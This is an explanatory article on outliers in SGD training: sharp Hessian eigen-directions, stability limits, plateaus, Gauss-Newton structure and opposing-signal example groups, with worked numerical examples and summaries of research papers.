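# Outliers in stochastic gradient descent and what they reveal about the loss landscape and training dynamics

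## What is an outlier in SGD, and what is a plateau?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training looks for weights that give a low loss, which is a number measuring the network's errors on a set of training examples. At each step, SGD takes a few examples, works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss on them fastest, and makes that change. It repeats this thousands or millions of times.

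In most networks, the loss curves steeply along a handful of directions and is nearly flat along the rest, and a small set of training examples has far larger gradients than the others. Researchers call both the steep directions and these examples outliers. They explain much of the behavior seen in SGD training, including oscillation, sudden spikes and a limit on the learning rate. Whether they also explain why training is often slow, or why it sometimes appears to stall, is harder to answer and requires some definitions first.

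### Gradient descent and SGD

Let w stand for all the weights together, and let ℓᵢ(w) be the loss on training example i. The full-batch loss L(w) is the average of the ℓᵢ over the whole training set. Its gradient, ∇L(w), is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which L rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a step the opposite way:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ)

Here t counts the steps, and η, the learning rate or step size, sets how far each one goes. Computing ∇L means going through all the data for the sake of a single step. SGD uses a cheaper estimate. At each step it draws a random minibatch of b examples and averages only their gradients:

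wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ, where gₜ is the average of ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ) over the minibatch

In the early 1990s, LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter's *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors* described SGD with b = 1, which updates after every example, as much faster than full-batch gradient descent on large problems.

Using minibatches introduces gradient noise, the difference between the minibatch gradient gₜ and the full-batch gradient ∇L(wₜ). This noise averages to zero over many random minibatches, so the average SGD step matches the full-batch step, but any one step can be far from it. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) models it as a random term with mean zero and its own covariance, so the noise can be much stronger along some directions than others.

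*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) illustrates the effect with a toy problem. There is one weight x, and the loss on example i is ½(x − aᵢ)², so a gradient step on that example moves x toward aᵢ. The full-batch loss is lowest at the mean of the aᵢ, where its gradient is zero. The gradient on almost any single example is nonzero there, so SGD with a fixed learning rate keeps fluctuating around the minimum. A bigger batch or a smaller learning rate makes the fluctuations smaller.

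### Curvature, the Hessian and sharpness

People usually picture L as a landscape in which the weights give a position on the map, the loss is the altitude, and training is a walk downhill. This picture is literal with two weights but only an analogy with millions. The analogy is slightly misleading because a real valley has one direction along its floor, while a valley in a neural network's loss can have millions.

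The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current weights. How far from that point it stays accurate depends on how quickly the slope changes, which is the curvature, or second derivative. For many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian H, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. A small move along an eigenvector of H changes the gradient only along that same direction, and the eigenvalue λ is the amount of change per unit of distance. A large positive eigenvalue means that the loss curves up steeply on both sides, like the walls of a ravine. An eigenvalue near zero means that the slope is nearly constant, and a negative one means that the loss curves downward. If the landscape is a simple bowl, its contour lines are ellipses (ellipsoids in higher dimensions), and the eigenvectors are their axes.

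Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss. Other papers have used the word for other quantities, many of them meant to predict how well a network does on new data. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses it only for the largest eigenvalue and makes no claim about new data, and it is sensible to do the same here.

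A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so nobody writes out the full matrix for a large network. LeCun and colleagues computed it for a digit-recognition network with 1,278 free weights, but mainly to check a shortcut. The product of the Hessian H with any vector v is approximately the gradient at weights w + αv minus the gradient at w, divided by the small number α. This takes two gradient computations and doesn't require the matrix. Repeatedly multiplying a random v by H, and rescaling each time, turns v toward the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. About ten rounds gave a good estimate.

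### The stability limit

Curvature limits the learning rate, and a single weight is enough to show why. Take the loss L(w) = ½λw², a parabola with its minimum at zero and curvature λ everywhere. Its slope at w is λw, so a gradient descent step gives

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηλwₜ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ

Each step multiplies w, the displacement from the minimum, by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps w = (1 − ηλ)ᵗw₀. If ηλ is below 1, the factor lies between 0 and 1 and w approaches the minimum from one side. If ηλ = 1, w reaches the minimum in one step. If ηλ is above 1, the factor is negative, so each step overshoots the minimum and w changes sign. These overshoots shrink when ηλ is below 2 and grow when it is above 2.

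With λ = 20 and a start at distance 1, the thresholds fall at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1:

| Learning rate η | ηλ | Factor 1 − ηλ | Position at steps 0 to 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1, 0.2, 0.04, 0.008, 0.0016 | Steady approach |
| 0.09 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 1, −0.8, 0.64, −0.51, 0.41 | Oscillates and converges |
| 0.11 | 2.2 | −1.2 | 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73, 2.07 | Oscillates and diverges |

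In the last row the loss rises from 10 to about 43 in four steps. Raising the learning rate by about a fifth, from 0.09 to 0.11, makes a working run diverge.

On a bowl in many dimensions, each coordinate along an eigenvector of the Hessian is multiplied by 1 − ηλᵢ at each step, independently of the others, where λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a bowl with eigenvalues 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the steep coordinate shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step, flipping sign each time, and the gentle one by a factor of 0.91. At η = 0.11, the gentle coordinate still converges, at 0.89 per step, but the steep one grows without bound, and so does the loss. The sharpest direction therefore determines whether the whole run is stable. Gradient descent with learning rate η is stable on a bowl only if the sharpness is below 2/η, which is called the stability limit.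 For η = 0.01, the limit is 200.

A quadratic approximates a real network's loss only near a given point, because the Hessian changes as the weights move. A run that crosses the limit tends not to diverge but to enter the edge of stability, a regime where the sharpness hovers near 2/η while the loss keeps falling unevenly. Under SGD, the limit on full-batch sharpness is lower than 2/η because the stability of each step depends on the curvature of its minibatch's loss. Andreyev and Beneventano found that full-batch sharpness settles below 2/η under SGD, and further below it for smaller batches.

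### Three meanings of "outlier"

In ordinary statistics, an outlier is an observation at an abnormal distance from the other values in a sample, according to *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. The analyst must decide what counts as abnormal. One common rule takes the range covered by the middle half of the data and flags any value that lies more than one and a half times the width of that range beyond either end. In NIST's sample of 90 numbers, the rule flags one value, 1441, which is above the upper cutoff of 1211.

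Robust statistics adds a story about where such points come from. In the Huber contamination model, which Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, take as their starting point, the data come from a mixture

D′ = (1 − ε)D + εN

where D is the distribution of interest, N is arbitrary noise, and ε is the small fraction of corrupted points. The outliers are the points drawn from N. They carry no information about D, and a good estimator limits the damage they do. When some sources are dirtier than others, Chaudhuri and colleagues show, the best estimators may throw away everything above a certain corruption rate.

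One of the two kinds of outlier in SGD is an *outlier direction*, which is a direction in parameter space rather than a data point. Specifically, it is an eigenvector of the Hessian whose eigenvalue is well separated from most of the others. The few top eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and all directions orthogonal to them make up the bulk subspace.

An *outlier example* is a training example whose gradient, loss change or curvature is far larger than that of a typical example. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) finds such examples by tracking the loss on every training point and picking those whose loss rose or fell most in the last step. Many are clean images with correct labels. The groups examined in the paper also had much larger gradients than random examples, and much more curvature along the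 top eigenvector of the full loss's Hessian. This is a first hint that the two kinds of outlier are related.

Rosenfeld and Risteski decline to define outliers formally, for good reasons. Any threshold is arbitrary (they use twenty examples per group for their plots), and the set of outliers changes during training. It also depends on the network. When they trained a small network to fit a smooth polynomial at evenly spaced points, data with no outliers in NIST's sense, two neighbouring groups of points still behaved as outliers because the network had internal features that responded mainly to that part of the input. Whether an example is an outlier therefore depends on both the example and the current weights, so cleaning the dataset would not necessarily remove outliers.

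### Slow progress and plateaus

A plateau is a long stretch of training in which the loss barely moves before falling again. It is easy to confuse with slow progress, in which the loss falls steadily but only a little at each step.

Progress can be slow even in the bowl. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) uses a bowl with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Suppose gradient descent starts at distance 1 along each eigenvector, with a learning rate of 1. The first step removes all the error along the steepest direction and cuts the total loss by about 92%. By step 50 the error along the middle direction is also nearly gone, leaving mostly the error along the flattest direction, which shrinks by 1% a step. From then on, the loss halves about every 35 steps. On a linear axis this looks like a plateau, because everything after step 50 happens in the bottom third of a percent of the plot, but on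 a logarithmic axis it is a straight line sloping down.

Stable gradient descent on a fixed bowl cannot produce a true plateau, where the loss stalls and then starts falling faster again. The loss is a sum of terms that each shrink by a constant factor per step, and the fastest-shrinking terms vanish first, so the decline can only slow. It can speed up again only if the curvature changes during training or the loss curves downward somewhere, as it does at a saddle point. Both happen in real networks, and reports of plateaus in their training go back to the 1990s, according to *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020).

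Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, call a window of training a 10% plateau if its highest training loss is at most 10% above its lowest. They apply this test to the loss at every update, because a smoothed plot can hide large swings. Unlike the older usage, their definition doesn't require the loss to fall afterwards.

### What a flat loss can hide

The loss summarizes the whole network's performance in one average. Weights can move far along flat directions without changing it. Improvements on some examples can cancel out worse results on others, and one part of a network can improve well before the parts that depend on it can use the improvement.

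Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, measured an example of this last kind. They trained a one-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models, to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped abruptly. They also tracked the network's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier inputs each output draws on. The share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, with a notable rise between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly fell. The main runs used Adam, a variant of SGD that scales the step separately for each weight, but SGD gave similar results.

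The idea of "hidden progress" behind flat curves owes much to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022), which studied networks learning parity, or whether an odd number of a few particular input bits are on. Wide networks whose units computed powers of their input were an exception, with no plateau and progress visible in the error curve as it happened. Networks with the more common ReLU units, which pass positive values and zero out negative ones, had plateaus at every batch size.

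In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's own experiment, a small network learned addition modulo 31. In all 20 runs, it got every training pair right throughout steps 4,500 to 12,000, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same steps, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose from zero to above 90%. The loss can stay level above zero after every training answer is right because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, measures confidence as well as correctness. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026), small networks learned to imitate a teacher network while the loss stayed flat or rose for thousands of steps. In the six cleanest cases, keeping only the input directions the network had come to rely on most and refitting its output layer gave a training loss five to eleven times lower.

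Both studies used optimizers whose steps have a fixed length however small the gradient becomes. A plain SGD step shrinks with the gradient, so the results show that a flat loss and rapid change can coexist, but not how often they do in an ordinary SGD run.

Oscillation can also hide progress. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) splits the loss of full-batch gradient descent into the loss along a smoothed path through weight space and an extra amount from bouncing across the steep directions. The loss along the smoothed path falls steadily even while the measured loss fluctuates.

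A few directions and a few examples dominate the gradient, but learning may happen elsewhere. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found the gradient concentrated in the dominant subspace and took this as a sign that learning might happen there. But in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), restricting SGD to that subspace partway through training stopped the loss from falling, while steps confined to the bulk lowered it as fast as ordinary SGD. The same question about examples is newer, and *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) approaches it by halving the learning rate mid-run and comparing what different groups of images gain or lose.

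## Why does the loss curve so much more in a few directions?

Deng and colleagues credit Sagun and co-authors, in papers from 2016 and 2017, with the finding that the Hessian has a few large eigenvalues while most are near zero. In 2019 Ghorbani and co-authors observed that gradients lie mostly along the outlier eigenvectors. In papers from 2019 and 2020, Papyan connected the outliers to the classes in the data. For example, a network that sorts images into ten classes tends to have about ten outliers.

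### The spectrum in small and large networks

In a very small network, the whole Hessian fits in memory, so its eigenvalues can be computed exactly. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) trained a digit classifier with 386 weights, whose Hessian has about 149,000 entries. Most of the eigenvalues were near zero or slightly negative, and only a few were clearly positive, the largest about 6. A small language model, trained on a toy task with Shakespeare's text, had a spectrum of the same shape, but its largest eigenvalue was about 217. On bowls with these sharpnesses, gradient descent would be stable only at learning rates below 0.33 for the first network and below 0.0092 for the second.

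Dividing the eigenvalues into outliers and a bulk is still a simplification. In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that the eigenvalues of well-trained image networks and language models follow a power law, with the k-th largest roughly proportional to 1/kˢ for some exponent s. Such a spectrum has large eigenvalues at the top but no clear gap separating them from the rest. With s = 1, for example, the first eigenvalue is twice the second, while the tenth is only 10% larger than the eleventh. The number of outliers in these networks is therefore partly a matter of convention, though small classifiers often do have a clear gap.

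Tang and colleagues also found that the power-law structure of a language model's spectrum predicts during training how well the model will do on new data. Measures based on sharpness often predict this for image networks but were nearly useless for language models. The top eigenvalue alone is therefore not enough to predict how well these larger models will do on new data.

### Measuring a matrix too large to store

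Every large measurement still uses LeCun and colleagues' shortcut for multiplying the Hessian by a vector, which Pearlmutter made exact in 1994. For a fixed vector v, ∇L(w)·v is a single number that depends on w, and its gradient is Hv. A program can therefore compute Hv by running backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, a second time.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, needed a method for models whose weights are spread over many processors, and went back to differences of gradients, now taken on both sides of w:

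Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε

If the step ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding errors obscure the difference between the two nearly equal gradients. In Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, Granziol and Juarev saw clear outliers for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the outliers disappeared and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. A report that a large model has no outliers may therefore reflect a bad choice of ε.

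Repeated multiplication by H uses only the latest vector and throws the earlier ones away. Lanczos iteration keeps the information from all of them:

1. Start with a random vector q₁ of length 1.
2. Compute Hqₖ, and subtract the parts of it that lie along qₖ and qₖ₋₁.
3. Rescale what is left to length 1. This is qₖ₊₁.
4. Repeat m times, recording the amounts subtracted and the rescaling factors.

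The recorded numbers fill a small m × m matrix whose only nonzero entries are on the diagonal and next to it. Its eigenvalues approximate those of H, and the largest and smallest, which include the outliers, become accurate first. Rounding errors can produce spurious copies of an eigenvalue, called ghosts. Programs avoid them by making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones again, which requires storing those vectors. Running the procedure from several random starts also gives an estimate of the whole spectrum's density.

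Nearly all the computation in a Lanczos step is one Hessian-vector product, so the method is slow but feasible at almost any model size. The software in *HessFormer* (2025) estimated hundreds of leading Hessian eigenvalues for a language model with 70 billion weights on one machine with eight processors. Granziol and Juarev went on to a 120-billion-weight model from OpenAI, but they ran only ten Lanczos steps, on short passages of text and without the correction for ghosts, and they describe the plot as indicative. It showed some very large negative eigenvalues as well as positive ones, which matters for plateaus.

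Treating each layer separately can give badly wrong answers, though it takes less computation. In a language model with 0.6 billion weights, Granziol and Juarev multiplied the full Hessian by a random vector and compared the result with a version that ignored all curvature between layers. The error was about as large as the true product (a relative error of 0.94), so in this model, at least, the curvature links weights in different layers.

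### The Gauss-Newton decomposition

The reason for the outliers becomes visible when the Hessian is split into two parts, using nothing more than the chain rule. Take one training example, and let f₁, …, f_C be the network's outputs for it, one per class. The loss ℓ depends on the weights only through these outputs, so its slope along weight wⱼ is

∂ℓ/∂wⱼ = Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂f_c)(∂f_c/∂wⱼ)

Now differentiate again, with respect to another weight wₘ. Each term is a product of two factors, and both change as wₘ moves, so the product rule gives two sums:

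∂²ℓ/∂wₘ∂wⱼ = Σ_c Σ_d (∂f_c/∂wₘ)(∂²ℓ/∂f_c∂f_d)(∂f_d/∂wⱼ) + Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂f_c)(∂²f_c/∂wₘ∂wⱼ)

Let Jᵢ be the matrix of slopes of example i's outputs, with one row per output and one column per weight, and let Aᵢ be the small C × C matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Averaging over all n examples gives

H = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c (∂ℓᵢ/∂f_c) ∇²f_c(xᵢ)

The first part is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which would be the whole Hessian if the network's outputs were linear in its weights. The second part holds the curvature of the outputs themselves, with each output weighted by ∂ℓᵢ/∂f_c. For cross-entropy, that weight is the predicted probability of class c, minus 1 if c is the correct class, so it shrinks toward zero as the predictions approach the labels. Papyan attributes the top outliers to the Gauss-Newton part, based on measurements. With cross-entropy or squared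 error, that part has no negative eigenvalues, so any downward curvature must come from the second part.

A network with a single output and the squared loss ½(f − y)² shows how the first part produces outliers. Here Aᵢ is just 1, and Jᵢ is a single list of slopes, sᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ), which says how sensitive the output for example i is to each weight. Along any direction v of length 1, the Gauss-Newton curvature is

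(1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ·v)²

which is the average squared sensitivity of the examples along v. A direction is sharp when many examples respond to it, or when a few respond very strongly.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and each sensitivity is the sum of a shared vector u of length 1 and a private vector of length 3, with the private vectors perpendicular to u and to one another. The private part makes up nine-tenths of each squared length, but the matrix has one eigenvalue of 1.009, almost exactly along u, and 999 eigenvalues of 0.009. The outlier is 112 times as large as the bulk because the shared parts add up along one direction, while each private part has its own direction. If only 100 of the examples share u, the outlier falls to 0.109, still twelve times the bulk. If the shared part in those 100 examples is ten times as long, the outlier rises to about 10, so a strong feature in a tenth of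 the data can produce more curvature than a weaker feature in all of it.

The sensitivities are squared in the curvature, so their signs don't matter. Two groups of examples that pull the weights in opposite directions along u can cancel in the full-batch gradient while both add to the curvature, which is how opposing signals create sharp directions.

The same reasoning helps explain the power laws. *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026) splits the exponent s into the product αγ, where γ describes how quickly the strength of the gradient falls from one direction to the next and α describes how curvature scales with that strength. In the interior layers of two image networks, α was close to 2, so curvature grew roughly as the square of gradient strength, as expected for a matrix made of squares. Layers at the edges of those networks, and the layers of the language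 model GPT-2, deviated from this value.

### About one direction per class

With C outputs and cross-entropy, each example contributes C squares. Let p_ic be the probability that the network gives to class c on example i, and let g_ic be the gradient that example i would have if its label were c. The Gauss-Newton matrix is then

(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c p_ic g_ic g_icᵀ

Most of the curvature comes from examples on which the network is uncertain, because confident predictions add almost none. With two classes, the factor Aᵢ reduces to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and about 0.01 for one made with 99% confidence.

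For 10,000 images and ten classes, the sum has 100,000 terms, but only about ten directions stand out. Papyan attributes this to clustering among the terms. Images of the same class produce similar gradients, so he averaged the g_ic over all the images of each true class, then over the wrong labels. This left one vector per class, and these vectors accounted for the top outliers.

Liao and Kyrillidis (2026) describe the same directions more simply in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*. For any one image, the average of g_ic over all labels, weighted by the network's probabilities, is exactly zero. The weighted sum over the wrong labels therefore equals minus the gradient for the true label, times that label's probability. Papyan's averages over imaginary labels thus reduce to averages of real gradients, with one average g_c for each class.

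The full gradient g is the mean of these class gradients, weighted by class size. Liao and Kyrillidis found that g is much smaller than any one class gradient, which means the class gradients nearly cancel. Subtracting g from each leaves C vectors whose weighted sum is zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. With two classes of equal size, for example, the two vectors point in opposite directions along a single line.

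In their experiments with plain SGD and ten classes, these nine directions almost exactly matched the top nine eigenvectors of the Hessian for a small fully connected network trained on MNIST digits and a two-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. In a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalization, the overlap was only about 0.6 and the gap between outliers and bulk was no longer clear. Liao and Kyrillidis leave open why the match is so close and why the top eigenvalues separate from the rest.

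The same nine directions dominated the covariance of the gradient noise, plausibly because a minibatch with a few too many cats and too few dogs pushes the weights along the direction that separates the two classes. The noise is then strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. Ignashin and colleagues similarly found that, in a language model with 6.6 million weights, the noise variance along the 20 sharpest directions they measured was roughly proportional to the eigenvalue.

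The rule of one direction per class fails in some networks. *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019) reports the top 300 eigenvalues of a deep image network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and only about 20 were clearly larger than the rest. Language models choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and a gap after that many eigenvalues would be hard to see in a spectrum that follows a power law. It seems safer to say that outliers come from large groups of examples with a strong shared response, and that in small image classifiers those groups are the classes.

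### What theory can prove

The strongest theoretical support comes from a simplified setting that Ben Arous, Gheissari, Huang and Jagannath study in *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023), published in 2024 as *High-dimensional SGD aligns with emerging outlier eigenspaces*. The data come from k hidden classes, each a cloud of points around its own center in a high-dimensional space. In one task, a one-layer network learns to tell the clouds apart. In the other, a two-layer network learns a version of the XOR problem, in which four clouds share two labels and no straight boundary separates the labels.

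They prove that outlier eigenvalues emerge in both tasks, and that the outlier eigenvectors and the path of SGD align with a common subspace whose dimension depends on the number of hidden classes, not the dimension of the data. When the centers are perpendicular, SGD aligns with the eigenvector of the largest outlier, which separates from the other k − 1 outliers during training.

SGD can align with the outlier subspace even when learning fails. In the XOR task, SGD sometimes converges to a poor classifier. The outlier subspace then has fewer dimensions than there are hidden classes, but SGD still aligns with it. A network that has learned only three of the four clouds can therefore look as well aligned as one that has learned all four.

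The theorem about SGD's path applies after an initial period of training, when the clouds are well separated and there are many examples. *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) removes some of these conditions. It shows that if the noise within each cloud is low enough, at least one outlier exists at every point of the parameter space, for any ratio of examples to dimensions. In this model, then, the structure of the data is enough to create an outlier.

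When the data are clouds like these, the centers are all there is to learn, so the subspace that holds the outliers also holds everything useful. Real data, such as photographs, contain much more than class averages, so the theorem is little help in judging whether real networks learn in the outlier directions. Experiments that confine SGD to those directions suggest that they mostly do not.

### Do the outlier directions last?

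It makes little sense to speak of a network's dominant subspace unless the sharp directions last more than a few steps. In three image networks, Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the overlap between the subspaces spanned by the top ten eigenvectors at different times. The overlap is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. After about the first 100 steps, the overlap with much later steps remained substantial.

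Liao and Kyrillidis point out that comparing neighboring checkpoints makes any subspace seem stable if the learning rate is small enough, because the weights barely move. They therefore divided the change in the subspace by the distance the weights had moved. In their first two networks, subspaces of almost every size they tried overlapped almost perfectly from one checkpoint to the next, but only the nine-dimensional one was consistently stable by this stricter measure. In the network with batch normalization, the overlap stayed close to 1, but the subspace was not stable at all by that measure.

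They also derived a bound that explains why a wide gap between the outliers and the bulk keeps the dominant subspace nearly still. As the weights move, the curvature changes the class gradients, and the subspace turns only to the extent that these changes point outside it. The part that points outside is small when the curvature there is small. The bound assumes gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

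A subspace can stay stable while the eigenvectors within it rotate. Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026), in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, tracked the leading eigenvector in small fully connected networks over 100,000 steps. Their baseline was the distance between the leading eigenvectors of two unrelated random networks. Under SGD, the eigenvector slowed down during training, and its total movement leveled off below the baseline. Under Adam, it kept moving until its distance from its earlier position nearly reached the baseline.

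The Adam result doesn't show that the whole dominant subspace moved, because a leading eigenvector that turned freely within a fixed ten-dimensional subspace would also end up nearly perpendicular to where it began. The study also found that the leading eigenvector spread over more and more of the roughly 90,000 weights under SGD, while under Adam it concentrated on the equivalent of about ten.

The data fix a direction more firmly when its eigenvalue is further above the next one down. For example, if a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix has eigenvalues 10 and 1, adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries turns the top eigenvector by about 0.6 degrees. If the eigenvalues are 10 and 9.9, the same change turns it by about 32 degrees.

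Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, found this effect on a large scale in language models. The paper studied the gradient of each weight matrix, which is itself a matrix with its own leading directions, so the results concern the Hessian only indirectly. GaLore, a memory-saving optimizer, keeps only the top directions of each gradient (128 in these experiments) and recomputes them at intervals, on the assumption that they drift slowly. Thomas computed them twice at the same step, from separate halves of a batch. The two sets differed by 0.73 of the largest possible distance, almost the same as the 0.74 between sets computed a full interval apart. Most of the apparent drift was therefore sampling noise.

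Only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible between the two halves. Averaging over more data didn't make the others reproducible, because the spectrum has no gap near the 128th direction, where each value is only about 0.5% larger than the next. But the top directions, between a few and about 20 of them, held half of the gradient's squared size, and Thomas regards this small spike as real. In the Pythia family of language models, the number of reproducible directions fell as the models grew, from about 50 at 70 million weights to about 21 at 6.9 billion.

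## Which examples have the largest gradients, and why do they pull against each other?

A sharp direction requires a group of examples that all respond strongly to the same change in the weights. In small image classifiers, each class is such a group, but a much smaller group can have the same effect if it responds strongly enough. Rosenfeld and Risteski found that these small groups occur in several kinds of network and come in pairs, which they call opposing signals. Both groups in a pair contain the same conspicuous feature, such as a bright blue background, but have different correct answers, so a change in the weights that lowers the loss on one group raises it on the other.

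### Finding the groups

Rosenfeld and Risteski start from the examples whose loss rose or fell most in a single step of full-batch gradient descent. Neighboring steps give largely the same examples. One selection can mix several features, so they then sort the images by eye.

The change in loss is a stand-in for the gradient. To first order, a step of −η∇L changes the loss on example i by

Δℓᵢ ≈ −η ∇ℓᵢ·∇L

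An example's loss changes a lot in one step, up or down, when the example has a large gradient that lies along the step. Full-batch gradient descent already computes every example's loss, so recording these changes takes almost no extra computation. Computing a separate gradient or Hessian for each example in a large network would take a lot. However, tracking losses can miss an example whose gradient is large but perpendicular to the step.

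Few examples stand out in this way. In a ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, about half the training examples get worse at any given step. The changes in loss form a bell curve with a mean just below zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. Rosenfeld and Risteski also counted the examples far out in the tails, and there the curve departs from a normal distribution:

| Distance from the mean | Share of examples | Share in a normal distribution |
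|---|---|---|
| Over 2 standard deviations | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| Over 3 standard deviations | 1.5% | 0.27% |
| Over 4 standard deviations | 0.5% | 0.006% |

About 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images change by more than four standard deviations in a single step, compared with about three under a normal distribution.

### What the groups contain

In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to classify CIFAR-10 images by full-batch gradient descent. On a conference poster, Rosenfeld and Risteski plotted four pairs, each at a stage of training when it was the most prominent:

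| Shared feature | Steps plotted | One group | Opposing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-colored background | 0 to 60 | Planes | Other classes |
| Large areas of red | 110 to 170 | Cars | Other classes |
| Wheels and headlights | 2,750 to 2,810 | Cars | Trucks |
| Grass texture | 3,080 to 3,140 | Frogs | Other classes |

The features become more complex as training goes on, from plain colors to textures and parts of objects. Some predict the label without being part of the object. For example, most CIFAR-10 images with a bright blue sky show planes. Other features, such as wheels and headlights, indicate a vehicle but don't distinguish cars from trucks.

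The pattern also appeared in VGG-11, an older convolutional network, and in a small vision transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to images. Rosenfeld and Risteski trained all three networks from several random starts and published the most extreme images at four points in training, without sorting them by eye first. After one step, a network often switched to predicting one class for nearly every image with the feature. The features in the vision transformer's images were harder for a person to recognize.

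Language has opposing signals too. When GPT-2 was trained on web pages, one pair of opposing groups contained text that had just reached a colon. The next token was "the" in one group, where the colon fell in the middle of a sentence, and a newline in the other, where the colon introduced a list or a quotation. Another pair arose because some writers put the period inside the closing quotation mark and others put it outside, and the preceding words often don't reveal which convention a writer follows. Groups like the colon pair can be defined exactly by their tokens, so nobody has to judge by eye which sequences belong.

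The polynomial-fitting network shows that the feature need not be visible in the data. Its target was a Chebyshev polynomial, a curve that swings up and down between −1 and 1, so neighboring inputs can need quite different outputs. One group was a short interval of inputs and the opposing group was the points on either side of it, all between −1 and −0.5. Strengthening the network's response to this region would have made it fit one group better and the other worse.

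### Gradients cancel while curvatures add

We can model how such a pair affects the loss with a single weight w, the strength of the connection "sky means plane". Suppose the loss is ½(aw − 1)² on a plane with sky and ½(aw + 1)² on any other image with sky, where a is the sensitivity, or how much the output changes per unit change in w. The sky is a strong feature, so we set a = 20.

The gradients are a(aw − 1) and a(aw + 1), which at w = 0 come to −20 and +20. The curvature is a² = 400 in both groups. Now let each group make up 0.5% of the data, and let the other 99% of images have a sensitivity of 1 and their lowest loss at w = 0:

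| Group | Share of data | Gradient | Curvature | Share × gradient | Share × curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes with sky | 0.5% | −20 | 400 | −0.1 | 2 |
| Others with sky | 0.5% | +20 | 400 | +0.1 | 2 |
| All other images | 99% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Whole dataset | 100% | | | 0 | 4.99 |

The images with sky add nothing to the full-batch gradient but contribute 80% of the curvature. Curvature grows as the square of sensitivity, so the 1% of images with a sensitivity of 20 contribute more than the 99% with a sensitivity of 1. The other images would need a sensitivity of about 2 to contribute as much. The images with sky therefore lower the largest learning rate at which gradient descent on this weight is stable from about 2 to 0.4.

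If w moves from 0 to 0.05, the loss on planes with sky falls from 0.5 to 0 and the loss on the other images with sky rises from 0.5 to 2, but the average loss over the whole dataset rises by only about 0.006. A training curve can therefore look steady while the loss on a few hundred images swings widely.

### Why the remaining large gradients oppose each other

Suppose instead that all the images with sky showed planes, so that the loss on each was ½(aw − 1)². The total curvature would still be 4.99, but the gradients would add up instead of canceling. Gradient descent would move w to about 0.04, and the gradient on each of these images would shrink from 20 to 4. In the original example, w is already at its best value, and the images with sky still have gradients of 20.

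More generally, once w reaches its best value along some direction, the examples' gradients along that direction sum to zero. An example can keep a large gradient there only if the gradients of other examples cancel it. Examples that respond strongly and agree with one another lose most of their gradient early in training, because the network quickly fits them.

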